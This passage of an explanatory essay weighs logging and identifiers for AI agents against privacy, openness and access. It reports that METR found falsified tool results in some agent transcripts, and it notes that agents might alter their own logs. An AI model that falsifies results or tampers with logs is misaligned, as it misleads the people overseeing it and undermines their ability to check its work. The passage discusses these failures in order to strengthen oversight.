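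Logs would help more in such cases if the agents couldn't alter them. METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, though all of those it noticed were small tests. Someone also has to read the logs, as the Medicare breach showed. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents like these and have the most serious ones investigated further, ideally by independent researchers.

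A full log of an agent's work can compromise its user's privacy, since it may contain medical questions, purchases and letters. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, websites can combine their records and follow the user from site to site. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. An agent could show a different identifier to each site. An independent body could hold the key that links them and use it only after a serious incident, but it would then have a record that both thieves and governments would want.

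Identifiers could also make the web less open, because a site that can recognise agents can refuse them, as Amazon refused Meta's Muse. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, those who deal with agents may demand more information from them, such as certification. Matthew Gray needed no certification when he released the World Wide Web Wanderer as a student. A large company could easily supply it, but a student running a downloaded model at home might not be able to.

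Both objections are strongest for agents that only read public pages, where a wrong visit does little harm and people can browse anonymously. They are much weaker for agents that move money or change hospital records. People already have to log in to do these things, so asking an agent to name its operator would take away little privacy or access.

Some designs would also let users set explicit limits on what an agent may do for them, and keep a log that others can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* said in a November 2025 update that it was too early to tell whether such designs would work at scale. It listed cost, integration with existing systems, and resistance to tampering among the unsolved problems.
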